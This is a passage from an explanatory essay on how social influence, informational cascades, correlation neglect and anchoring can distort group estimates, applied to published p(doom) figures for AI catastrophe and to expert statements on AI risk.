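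Participants looked at pictures and estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of people in a crowd who were wearing hats. They answered once alone, then twice more, each time after seeing the average of their contacts' answers. They had a minute for each answer, and more accurate answers earned more money. Participants did not know which of the two kinds of network they were in, and the screen looked the same in both.

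These are the changes between the first and third answers:

| Measure | Four contacts each | Star | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers (standard deviation) | −43% | −42% | −3% |
| Error of the group's mean | −10% | no reliable change | no significant change |
| Error of the group's median | −12% | no reliable change | no significant change |

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, individual error fell by 23% in the equal networks, compared with 3% in the control groups. The mean also became more accurate in 12 of the 13 groups, according to the paper's appendix.

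Becker and his colleagues had expected the median to improve. The first answers were often skewed, with the median further from the truth than the mean, so moving everyone towards the mean would help the median. The improvement in the mean surprised them, because a DeGroot model in which everyone trusts themselves equally leaves the mean unchanged. The mean improved because people whose first answers were more accurate revised them less.

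More accurate people revised their answers less, even when the researchers compared only people whose first answers were equally far from their contacts' average (a correlation of 0.25 between error and size of revision). The comparison was needed because accurate people tend to start near the average of what they see, so they have less distance to move. Across the 59 sets of answers from equal networks, the mean improved most where the link between accuracy and smaller revisions was strongest.

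In the star networks, whether the group became more accurate depended on the central person's first answer. Suppose the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90. A central person who says 105 or 120 pulls the mean toward the truth, even though 120 is less accurate than the mean itself. One who says 70 pulls it away. The error of the mean fell by 43% when the central person's first answer was on the same side of the mean as the truth, and rose by 19% when it was on the other side. The gap between the central person's first answer and the group's mean strongly predicted how the mean would move, with a correlation of 0.92.

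The spread of answers shrank by almost exactly the same proportion in both kinds of network, so someone who saw only the answers converging could not have told whether the group was pooling its knowledge or following one randomly chosen person. Even in the equal networks, the spread fell by 43% while the mean's error fell by 10%, so judging by the spread would have exaggerated the gain in accuracy.

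Becker and colleagues argue that organisations may gain more by managing who sees whose estimates than by keeping people from seeing one another's. They also think the Zurich experiment, with groups of 12, was too small to detect the improvement they found. But their own result depends on a network they had to create, in which everyone had exactly four contacts and everyone's answers reached the same number of people. In public discussion of p(doom), some people's estimates reach many more people than others do.

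*Solving problems in social groups* (Bruggeman, 2017), a letter about the study in the same journal, begins from the older view that influence makes people converge on a single inaccurate idea, which Bruggeman calls groupthink. The three researchers accept in their published reply that a centralised network may help when the people at its centre are accurate, but say it can just as easily mislead the group if reputation is an unreliable guide to accuracy.

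### How much influence should the best person have?

Even a reliable reputation can carry too much weight. Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022), in *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks*, worked out the conditions for models like DeGroot's, assuming that first estimates are independent and that nobody is biased, so that people differ only in how much their estimates scatter around the truth. If x is each person's share of the influence and the shares add up to 1, then

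expected squared error of the group's average = the sum of x² × variance over all the people

In a group of three where one person's estimate has a variance of 1 and the other two have a variance of 2, equal influence gives an expected error of about 0.56. If the most accurate person has half the influence and the others a quarter each, the error falls to its minimum of 0.5. It rises back to 0.56 if the most accurate person has two thirds, and to 1 if the others copy that person. So the group does better than with equal influence only if the most accurate person has more than a third of the influence but less than two thirds. Tian and colleagues prove that the ideal is to give people influence in proportion to their accuracy, which here means the inverse of the variance. They also prove that giving more influence to less accurate people makes the group worse.

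The three people in the example were unbiased, but a real crowd may not be. If everyone else shares a large error, giving a lot of influence to someone who doesn't share it might make the crowd much more accurate.

### When the first answers are lopsided

Crowds also differ in the shape of their first answers. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that this shape determines whether centralised influence helps or harms. They describe the group's average after influence with a formula:

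average after influence = w × one person's first estimate + (1 − w) × average of all first estimates

If w is 0, everyone counts equally, and if it is 1, the whole group follows one person. The researchers assume everyone is equally likely to be that person.

Many estimation tasks produce lopsided answers like those in Zurich. Suppose the truth is 5, nine people answer 5 and a tenth answers 95. Their average is 14, nearly three times the truth. Now suppose one person, chosen at random, has a weight of 0.3, so that everyone else moves 30% of the way toward that person's answer. Nine times out of ten that person said 5, and the average falls to 11.3, which is closer to the truth. One time in ten that person said 95, and the average rises to 38.3.

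To test the idea, the researchers reanalysed four earlier experiments, in which 2,885 people in 99 groups had answered 54 estimation tasks. They scored each task by whether a lopsided (log-normal) or symmetrical (normal) distribution better fitted the first answers, and the lopsided one fitted better on most tasks. On those tasks, groups with more centralised influence ended up with less error, while on tasks with symmetrical answers, equal influence did better. For lopsided answers, at least, this is the opposite of the usual advice to keep influence equal.

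The evidence is less direct than it seems. Almaatouq and colleagues treat a group's average before people interact as the case of equal influence, and they assume that any interaction centralises influence because some people are more talkative, persuasive or stubborn. But a group with lopsided answers would also improve without a leader if the people with the wildest guesses corrected them after seeing everyone else's.

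The result also depends on the measure of accuracy. The theory uses how often the centralised estimate is closer to the truth than the estimate made with equal influence. In the example, the centralised estimate is closer nine times out of ten, but its average squared error is about 147, against 81 for equal influence, because its error in the tenth case is so large. The researchers acknowledge that other measures can change the comparison. Someone acting on a group's estimate may care more about avoiding one disastrous error than about usually being slightly closer.

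The best distribution of influence also depends on the right answer. If that answer had been 20 instead of 5, the same ten people would have done better with equal influence, no matter who the chosen person was.

### Whose numbers do people follow?

In both the theory and the experiment with star networks, the person at the centre is chosen at random. In ordinary life people choose whom to follow, and confidence is one of the things that influences their choice.

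In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) asked 59 people 15 general-knowledge questions. After each answer, participants saw one other person's answer and confidence, rated from 1 to 6, and could revise their own answer. They kept their answer 53% of the time, compromised 43% of the time and adopted the other answer 4% of the time. Most people kept their answer when they were more confident than the other person.

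The distance between the answers mattered too. When the other answer was within about 30% of their own, most people kept their answer and became more confident. The other answer had the most influence when the two differed by 30% to 110%, and less beyond that. If people treat probabilities in the same way, a published figure of 10% would have more effect on someone who thinks 6% than on someone who thinks 1%, who might dismiss it. But the questions all had factual answers between 100 and 999, and people may respond differently to estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

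Confidence was a weak guide to accuracy. Before people saw anyone else's answer, only the highest confidence rating was informative. Of the answers with that rating, 80% were good or very good, but at the next level down, 39% were bad or very bad. High confidence became even less informative after people had seen someone else's answer. Moussaïd and colleagues conclude that confidence indicates accuracy while people judge independently, but comes to indicate consensus once they influence each other.

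They then ran a simulation in which 52 people repeatedly met in pairs and revised their answers by the rules the experiment had suggested. Groups tended to converge on the answer of either a cluster of unsure people who happened to agree or a few highly confident individuals. When the two competed, the confident minority won once it made up about 15% of the group. The researchers call these confident people experts, but their influence came from their confidence, and they could be wrong. The group's final answer had no significant relationship to the truth. The 15% figure is only a prediction, since the simulation assumes that people respond in their hundredth conversation as they did in their first.

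Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026), in *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, measured how much weight people give to one other person's estimate. They asked 203 Americans to estimate the number of animals in a picture and another 213 to predict how each state would vote in the 2020 presidential election, then showed them another person's estimate and confidence. Participants moved on average 37% of the way towards that estimate in the first experiment and 30% in the second. These averages rose to 50% and 37% when participants were unsure and the other person was confident.

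Participants didn't know how accurate the other person was, so they were responding to confidence alone. In the election experiment, they also moved further when the other person had predicted the same winner. Their self-rated expertise made no clear difference. Gradassi and colleagues warn that anyone who wants influence can exploit this by sounding sure. People who state a p(doom) are usually unsure of it, and confident strangers had the most effect on participants who were unsure.

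### One published figure and a large survey

The same average weight, about 0.3, can show what a widely published estimate might do to a survey. Suppose that researchers would put p(doom) at 4% on average if they had never seen anyone else's figure, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Then a well-known person publishes an estimate of 10%, and every researcher moves 30% of the way towards it. The new average is

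0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 4% = 5.8%

The shift from 4% to 5.8% doesn't depend on the number of respondents. Adding respondents tends to bring the result closer to the influenced average of 5.8%, not to the original 4%. Each person's distance from the average has also shrunk by 30%, which reduces the variance to 0.7², or 49%, of what it was. With 100 respondents, the standard error of the mean would drop from 0.6 points to 0.42, so the survey would look more precise than one taken before the figure appeared.

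A published figure has a more one-sided influence than the central person in a star network. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, that person could see the others' average and revise, but a number in a newspaper doesn't change, however many people disagree with it. If respondents met the same figure again and gave it the same weight each time, as people in the DeGroot model would, the average would rise to 7.1% after the second time and 9.0% after the fifth. People who remember that they have already taken the figure into account would move less.

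Whether the figure makes the survey more accurate depends on the true probability. An average of 5.8% is closer to the truth than 4% only if the true probability is above 4.9%, the midpoint, and nobody knows whether it is.

The researchers' individual estimates, however, become more accurate on average in this example, whatever the true probability is. By the diversity prediction theorem, their average squared error was 36 plus the squared distance between 4% and the truth before the figure appeared. Afterwards it is 17.6 plus the squared distance between 5.8% and the truth. If the true probability were zero, this error would fall slightly, from 52 to 51.3, and for any higher probability it would fall by more.

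How accurate the well-known person must be for the survey to gain on average depends on the number of respondents and how much of their error they share. Suppose the respondents are unbiased and their errors are independent. With 100 respondents, giving the published figure a weight of 0.3 would improve the average only if its author's typical error were less than about a quarter of a respondent's. With 1,000 respondents, it would have to be less than a thirteenth. The requirement is much looser if the respondents' errors are correlated. With 100 respondents, a correlation of 0.1, and an author whose error is independent of theirs, the author's typical error would need to be only about a fifth smaller than a respondent's. An outsider with different information could therefore improve the average much more than a famous member of the same community who has read the same papers.

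The result also changes if people vary in how they respond. Suppose 30% of the researchers adopt the 10% figure outright, the other 70% ignore it, and those who adopt it are otherwise typical. The average is still 5.8%, but the variance falls by only 9%. A survey could therefore be as far from its independent average as before while showing almost as much disagreement as independent answers would. A cluster of answers at exactly 10% would be a clue, but it might be there anyway because people like round numbers.

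### Why lopsided p(doom) answers don't settle the matter

p(doom) answers are so lopsided partly because someone who disagrees with a typical answer of 5% can go at most 5 points lower but up to 95 points higher.

Multiplying probabilities may also skew people's estimates. Suppose everyone multiplies three probabilities, and at each step half of them choose 20% and half choose 80%, independently of their other choices. Although the choices are symmetric at each step, one person in eight ends up at 51.2%, three in eight at 12.8%, three in eight at 3.2% and one in eight at 0.8%. The mean is 12.5%, but half the group is at 3.2% or below.

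Almaatouq and colleagues' finding that a few influential voices can improve some kinds of estimates does not clearly extend to p(doom). Their study covered quantities with known true values, and the few extreme answers in such tasks are usually mistakes. People who put p(doom) at 60% might be making gross errors or might be the only ones who have understood the danger, and the answers would be equally skewed in both cases.

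The skew also depends on the wording of the survey question. If the survey asked for the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and people answered consistently, the median would be 95% and the mean about 84%. The long tail would then be on the low side, and a log-normal curve would probably fit the answers badly. The same opinions would then seem to call for equal influence. The experiment with networks of 40 people similarly asked some groups what percentage of a crowd was wearing hats and others what percentage was not, to produce differently shaped distributions of answers.

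*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an earlier model by Mavrodiev, Schweitzer and a colleague of the Zurich experiment. In the model, as in Zurich, people who see the arithmetic mean of lopsided answers tend to revise upwards, which raises the group's geometric mean. If the truth is below where the geometric mean started, any influence makes the group less accurate. If the truth is far above, influence helps. If it is only slightly above, a little influence helps, but more carries the group past the truth.

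People in the model get no feedback on whether they are getting closer to the right answer, and the researchers say their result holds only under that condition. They suggest that a policymaker with some idea of how wrong a crowd is could encourage or discourage influence accordingly. That may be practical for a group that regularly estimates similar things, such as next month's sales, because its past errors show which way it tends to miss, but a group estimating the risk of extinction has no past errors to learn from.

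## How can a few early answers set the ones that follow?

The students in Zurich and the online groups of 40 all gave a first answer before they saw anyone else's. People who state a p(doom), however, do so one after another over years, and the later ones have usually heard some of the earlier figures. In 1992 two papers showed that answering in turn can lead a group to a wrong answer even if everyone in it is rational and wants only to be right. One was *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. The economist Abhijit Banerjee wrote the other independently, using the choice of a restaurant as an example.

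Suppose 100 people take turns choosing between restaurants A and B, and A has a slightly better reputation. Each person also has a private tip, and the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes there. The second person works out that the first must have had a tip for A. That cancels their own tip for B and leaves only the reputation, so they go to A too. They would have gone there whatever their tip, so the third person learns nothing from their choice and faces the same calculation. All 100 end up at A, although they would have chosen B if they had pooled their tips.

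Economists call this an informational cascade, a sequence in which each person rationally copies earlier choices and ignores their own evidence.

### Why the third person ignores their own evidence

In the model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people choose in turn between A and B, one of which is right and neither of which has a better reputation. Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the right option with probability p, where p is more than a half. They can see every earlier choice but none of the earlier signals. They gain nothing by conforming, and anyone who finds the two options equally likely to be right tosses a coin.

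Suppose p is 0.7. The first person has only their own signal and follows it, so everyone else can tell what it was. If the second person's signal agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and the second person tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two people both chose B, and the third has a signal for A. The first person's signal for B cancels the third person's signal for A, so the only evidence left is the second person's choice. If B is right, the second person chooses B with probability 0.85, because their signal points to B 70% of the time and the coin picks B in half of the remaining 30%. If B is wrong, they choose it with probability 0.65. The odds are therefore 0.85 to 0.65 in favour of B, a probability of about 57%, so the third person chooses B against their own signal.

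The third person would have chosen B whichever way their own signal pointed, so the fourth can't learn anything from that choice. The fourth person is therefore in the same position as the third and also chooses B, as does everyone after them. Even after a thousand people have chosen B, the evidence behind their agreement is still the first two choices. If the first two people had disagreed, their signals would have cancelled, the third person would have been in the same position as the first, and no cascade would have started at this point.

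### How often everyone follows a mistake

Suppose A is right. After two people have chosen, there are three possibilities:

| First two choices | Probability | At p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | p(1 + p)/2 | 0.595 |
| Both wrong | (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 | 0.195 |
| They disagree | p(1 − p) | 0.21 |

For both to be wrong, the first person must have a misleading signal, which has probability 1 − p. The second must either have a misleading signal too or have a correct one and lose the coin toss, which together have probability (1 − p) + p/2, or (2 − p)/2. Whenever a pair disagrees, the process starts again with the next two people, so in the long run only the first two rows matter. The chance of a wrong cascade is the second row divided by the sum of the first two:

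(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

If each person's private signal is right 70% of the time, the chance of a wrong cascade is about 25%. Cascades also start quickly. With signals of this quality, the chance that none has started after ten people have chosen is about 0.04%, and even with almost worthless signals it is below 0.1%.

The next table compares the cascade with one person deciding alone and with a majority vote among eleven people who cannot see each other's choices.

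| p | One person wrong | Cascade wrong | Independent majority of 11 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6% | 0.03% |

If each person's own information is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), someone who joins a long queue and copies the people ahead lowers their chance of error from 30% to 25%. But a majority vote of the queue is much less reliable than a majority vote of eleven independent people, however long the queue is.

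The chance of a wrong cascade depends on what undecided people do. If they followed their own signal instead of tossing a coin, the second person's choice would always reveal that person's signal, and the chance at p = 0.7 would fall to about 16%.

It also matters who goes first. Suppose the first person's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Everyone else defers to the slightly better signal, so the whole queue is right 71% of the time. If the first person's signal is right only 69% of the time, the second person trusts their own, and their choice gives the third person new information. People far down the queue are then right about 80% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the best-informed person is likely to go first, because they have the least to gain from waiting. The group would do better if the best-informed people spoke last.

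Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, it is easy to break. A public announcement slightly less informative than one person's private signal can make the next person use their own evidence again. When each private signal has a 75% chance of being right, a queue of 1,000 people ends up in the right cascade 81% of the time. That rises to 86% if an average of one piece of public evidence arrives during the sequence, and to 98% with an average of ten. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a New Mexico village where 84 farmers were offered a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. Adoption rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse.

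### Do real people follow the model?

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published an early laboratory test in 1997. They used two urns, one with two light balls and one dark, the other with two dark balls and one light. Six students took turns privately drawing a ball from the same urn, putting it back, and publicly guessing which urn it was, with a cash reward for a correct guess. The color of each ball therefore indicated the correct urn two thirds of the time. When the early guesses made a cascade possible, one formed about 70% of the time, and some of these cascades were wrong.

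Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and added a version that rewarded people for agreeing with the others. They also observed substantial cascades. Identical guesses don't prove a cascade, though, because people's private evidence may agree. The experiment in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Kariv, 2004) therefore measured participants' beliefs as well as their choices.

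People trust their own evidence more than the model predicts. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 cascade experiments and found that participants went against their own signal in fewer than half of the cases where doing so would have been the better choice. A rational person should do so once the odds that their signal is wrong exceed 1 to 1, but the average participant waited until they exceeded 2 to 1.

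Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, think this exaggerates the mistake. Weizsäcker had estimated from the data how often signals were right, although the experiments fixed that number. When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true values on a similar collection of 30,683 decisions, participants made the better choice 60% of the time when it meant following others, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%, and 92% of the time when it meant following their own signal. The odds at which they switched to following others fell to about 1.6 to 1.

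Even this lower threshold is enough to disrupt the textbook cascade. At p = 0.7, the third person should copy the first two when the odds against their own signal are only 1.3 to 1, so a typical participant who worked out those odds correctly would stick with their signal. That makes them slightly less accurate but reveals their evidence to everyone after them. But a participant who assumed that an undecided second person would follow their own signal, instead of tossing a coin, would put the odds at 2.3 to 1 and copy.

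### Voting in turn and voting first

It is easy to calculate what people should do in experiments with urns and balls, but harder for most questions. Vincenz Frey and Arnout van de Rijt used ordinary knowledge questions in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*. According to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, a 2020 summary by the European University Institute, people in groups of 10 to 14 took turns answering 30 two-choice questions. In one condition they could see how many earlier people had chosen each answer, and in the other they could not.

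The *Appendix to “Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd”* gives the results for the 25 questions that most people answered correctly on their own. Over eight sessions, the majority was right 179 times out of 200 when people could not see earlier votes and 160 times out of 200 when they could. The independent groups did better in seven sessions and tied in the eighth. But individual votes were more accurate when people could see the earlier ones. This matches the cascade model, in which copying helps the person who copies but makes the majority less reliable.

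In an online experiment, Frey and van de Rijt extended the queues to 100 people. Early mistakes on easy questions eventually disappeared, but on difficult ones a wrong majority could persist to the end. People in the second half of the queue also followed earlier votes more closely than those in the first half, so a wrong majority had more influence the longer it lasted.

On questions that most people got wrong when working alone, large groups whose members saw earlier votes reached a correct majority 30% of the time, compared with 9% for independent groups. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that a few early correct votes may have prompted later voters to think about the question differently. This result is less secure than the others because the experiments included few such questions and groups of 15 showed no similar gain.

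Frey and van de Rijt contrast voting in turn with earlier experiments in which people voted independently, saw the others' votes and then revised their own. Influence improved the group's answer in those experiments, but Frey and van de Rijt did not test that procedure. Voting independently first doesn't always help. In *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, Yang and Grenier describe a 2022 experiment in which influence tended to help when more than half the group was right at first and to harm when fewer were.

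Yang and Grenier's own model shows why the starting point matters so much. In its simplest form, the chance that someone answers correctly is

(1 − w) × I + w × S(x)

where I is how often people are right on their own, w is the weight they give to others and x is the share of others who are right. S(x) is x²/(x² + (1 − x)²), which exaggerates the majority, so that if 60% of others choose an answer, S is about 69%.

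Suppose people are right 60% of the time on their own and give others a weight of 0.8. If they keep revising, the share who are right settles at about 91% if it starts above about 47%, and at about 14% if it starts below. A large group that votes independently first will usually start near 60% and end near 91%. If people vote in turn, the share who are right among the first few can easily be below 47%. When three people vote on their own judgement, there is a 35% chance that at most one is right. This is less dangerous than it sounds in the version of the model for voting in turn, because early voters give others' votes little weight.

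Yang and Grenier reanalysed four experiments, looking at questions that people working alone got right between 40% and 60% of the time. In some of the experiments, the groups under social influence had split into two clusters, as the model predicts.

### Why a probability reveals more than a vote

A rational cascade is much harder to start when people share a p(doom), because they report a probability instead of choosing between two options. Suppose A and B start out equally likely, and each person has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The first person has a signal for A and says A is 70% likely. The second also has a signal for A, and combining the two gives 84%. The third has a signal for B, which cancels one of the others, so they say 70%. The fourth person can work out all three signals from the sequence 70%, 84%, 70%. If the third person could only choose A or B, they would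 have chosen A whichever signal they had, and the fourth would have learned nothing from that choice.

Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 result by the economist Lee that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, their behaviour ordinarily converges on the right one. Someone who has seen ten other estimates could therefore still add useful information by giving their own, as long as readers could work out how much of it was new.

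To do that, readers would need to know how good each person's evidence was, in what order people spoke and which figures each had already seen. The participants in the example know all of this, but readers of p(doom) estimates usually know none of it. If a professor says 15%, readers can't tell how much of that figure comes from her own judgment and how much from estimates she had already seen.

People also round their estimates. Suppose the best-known estimate is 10%, and a researcher has private evidence that would raise it to 12%. If she rounds to the nearest ten, she says 10%, and nobody can distinguish her from someone with no private evidence. Rounding to tens leaves only eleven possible answers, so some information can be lost, as it is when people vote between two options, although much less.

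### Counting the first estimate twice

When readers don't know who has copied whom, they may treat every estimate as a separate opinion. This mistake, called correlation neglect, gives too much influence to whoever answered first.

Suppose three researchers would say 20%, 10% and 10% if each worked alone. If the evidence behind each view is equally good, their best joint estimate is the average, 13.3%. The first publishes 20%. The second averages that figure with her own 10% and publishes 15%. She has made no mistake, since those are the only two views she knows.

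The third researcher sees 20% and 15%, adds his own 10%, and averages the three to get 15%. The second researcher had reached her 15% by averaging her own view with the first researcher's. The first researcher's view therefore makes up half of his answer, his own a third, and the second researcher's a sixth, though he thinks he has weighted all three equally. If he had known how she reached 15%, he could have worked out that her own view was 10% and averaged the three views to get 13.3%.

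If each researcher publishes the average of her own view and all the figures published before hers, the first researcher's view makes up half of every later estimate. From the third estimate on, the first two researchers' views together make up two thirds. If everyone's errors are independent and equally large, an estimate late in a long sequence is as accurate as the average of about 3.4 independent people's views. In the DeGroot model, people's influence depends on who can see them and how much they trust themselves, but here the order in which they publish is enough to make their influence unequal.

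People who treat each estimate as separate evidence, instead of averaging, can go much further wrong. Suppose everyone starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and only the first person finds any new evidence, which doubles the odds. The estimates then develop like this:

| Person | What they think they have seen | Odds | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Their own evidence | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Second | One doubling | 2 to 9 | 18% |
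| Third | Two doublings | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Fourth | Two doublings and a quadrupling | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Fifth | All of these and a sixteenfold rise | 256 to 9 | 97% |

In a 2010 paper, the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin analysed this kind of mistake, which they called naive herding. Naive herders assume that each earlier person's action reflects only that person's private information. Eyster and Rabin showed that such people can become completely confident in a wrong answer, even in settings where rational people would never herd on one. On average, watching others can leave them worse off than relying on their own evidence would.

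The averaging version is a more plausible description of real discussions of AI risk than the table, because real discussions don't climb from 10% to 97% in five steps. It also fits the finding from the urn experiments that people give others too little weight. A researcher might give everyone else only 30% of the weight and still count one influential estimate several times within that 30%.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann asked participants to estimate an unknown number from several reports. In one condition, each report combined new information with a number participants had already seen. Correcting for the repetition took simple arithmetic that most participants could do. Some made the correction, but many took the reports at face value and so gave the shared number too much weight. Estimates improved considerably when the experimenters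 drew attention to the underlying independent information.

Participants in that experiment had all the information they needed to find the overlap, but someone reading about AI risk may not. They might see a survey with a median of 10%, a newspaper article that gives "about one in ten" without naming the survey, and a podcast guest who says 10% because he read the article. Even a careful reader could count these as three sources unless they traced each one back to the survey.

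### Where AI risk does come down to a yes or no

Some public judgements about AI risk are coarser than a probability, and the original cascade model fits them better. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People can only sign such a statement or not, so someone whose p(doom) is 2% and someone whose p(doom) is 50% might both sign it, and their signatures would look the same.

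Later signers could see that eminent people had already signed. Someone slightly less expert might reasonably defer to them, as in the example where the first person is right 71% of the time, and the hundredth signature would then add little evidence beyond the first few. But many signers had studied the question for years and may have had strong evidence of their own. Readers can't tell from the names alone who deferred and who relied on their own evidence.

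A petition also differs from the model because it shows who signed but not who declined. In the model, a person who sees three As and two Bs knows that opinion is divided, but someone who sees 300 signatures cannot tell whether 400 people considered the statement or 4,000. People may also sign for reasons that have little to do with how likely they think extinction is, such as wanting governments to pay attention or wanting to support a colleague.

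The same coarseness appears when officials or journalists ask whether experts think the risk is "serious". A researcher who would say 3% if asked for a number might say yes because respected colleagues have, and the next person then hears one more expert agree. If much of the agreement arose this way, it could disappear quickly. If an expert changed their mind or one finding was widely publicised, many people might go back to their own evidence, as the farmers did once they had tasted the corn.

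## How far does a number seen beforehand pull a probability estimate?

People in an informational cascade copy earlier choices because those choices contain information. A number can shift an estimate even when it contains no information. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) with a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100. They spun it in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Then they asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

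Tversky and Kahneman found that people's estimates shift toward a previously seen number even when it carries no information, an effect they called anchoring. Paying people for accuracy did not weaken the effect.

An anchor can also come from someone's own unfinished arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. Both groups probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there. Neither group guessed nearly high enough, since the correct answer is 40,320.

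The same habit can distort a probability built up from several steps. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, a 48% chance, to betting on one draw from a bag that was half red. But they preferred that single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, a 52% chance. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the chance of a single draw and don't adjust far enough.

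Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe requires five things to happen, each 80% likely given the ones before, should arrive at 33% but may settle on a much higher figure. Someone who sees ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, should arrive at 40% but may settle on a much lower one. The way people calculate p(doom) can therefore push their estimates up or down before they see anyone else's.

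### Measuring the pull

Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, worked out a way to put a size on the effect. They first asked a calibration group, who saw no anchors, to estimate a set of quantities. They then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as low and high anchors for other participants, so both anchors were numbers that some people would have given unprompted. The anchoring index compares how far the answers moved with how far apart the anchors were:

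anchoring index = (median with high anchor − median with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the answers were as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36.

The Many Labs project, an international effort to repeat well-known psychology experiments, gave four of these estimation problems to about 5,000 people. The indices below use mean answers instead of medians.

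| Quantity | Low anchor | High anchor | Mean answer, low anchor | Mean answer, high anchor | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 | 50,000 | 3,200 | 26,700 | 0.47 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 | 5 million | 1.03 million | 3.00 million | 0.41 |
| Height of Mount Everest, in feet | 2,000 | 45,500 | 11,800 | 34,500 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco to New York, in miles | 1,500 | 6,000 | 2,850 | 3,990 | 0.25 |

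The project changed one detail by telling participants whether the true figure was above or below the anchor instead of asking them, as *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, an essay on LessWrong, points out. The anchors therefore carried a little information. Anyone who had thought that Chicago had 100,000 inhabitants was right to revise that estimate after learning that it had more than 200,000. But this can't explain most of the movement in estimates, because few people needed to be told that Everest is more than 2,000 feet high.

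The essay also notes that, unlike most effects the project tested, anchoring came out much larger than in the original study, yet the index for Chicago was lower. It was 0.93 in the original, where the answers were 600,000 and 5.05 million, and 0.41 in the replication. Part of the explanation may be that the project measured effects by dividing the difference between groups by the spread of answers within them. That measure can rise while the index falls if the answers are less spread out.

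In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 measurements and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. If two groups' answers follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of that size means a random person from the higher group gives a higher answer than a random person from the lower group about 72% of the time. The average stayed large after they allowed for extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. But results varied between studies far more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor guide to any particular question.

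### When a number has little effect

Anchoring is much weaker when people merely happen to come across a number, for instance in a product's name. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports reduced or null effects for such incidental anchors. Published studies of them suggested an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, even after correction for publication bias. But when Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated one of these experiments on a large sample in *Many Labs 2*, the effect was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

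Anchors also seem to have less influence on what people will pay than early studies reported. *Anchoring in economics* combined 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell and found a moderate effect.

Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, reviewed when anchoring occurs. People have to attend to the number. In one experiment, five pages of calculations with large numbers raised people's later estimates of cancer incidence, but one page did not. The number also has to be on the same scale as the answer. Researchers asked one group of Toronto residents whether they would pay $25 to clean up some lakes, and another group whether they would pay $200. Those who then estimated the average resident's contribution gave means of $14 and $36, an anchoring index of 0.13. Those who instead estimated what percentage of residents would pay $100 gave 24% and 29%,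 but the difference was not significant.

An anchor on the same scale as an estimate can have less effect if it describes a different quantity. Considering a figure for the height of the Brandenburg Gate shifted people's estimates of its height much more than their estimates of its width, although both were in metres. A forecast that AI will take over 60% of office work should therefore affect someone's p(doom) less than another person's p(doom) would, though both are percentages. A published p(doom) is on the right scale, describes the right quantity and could itself be the answer, which are the features that make an anchor effective.

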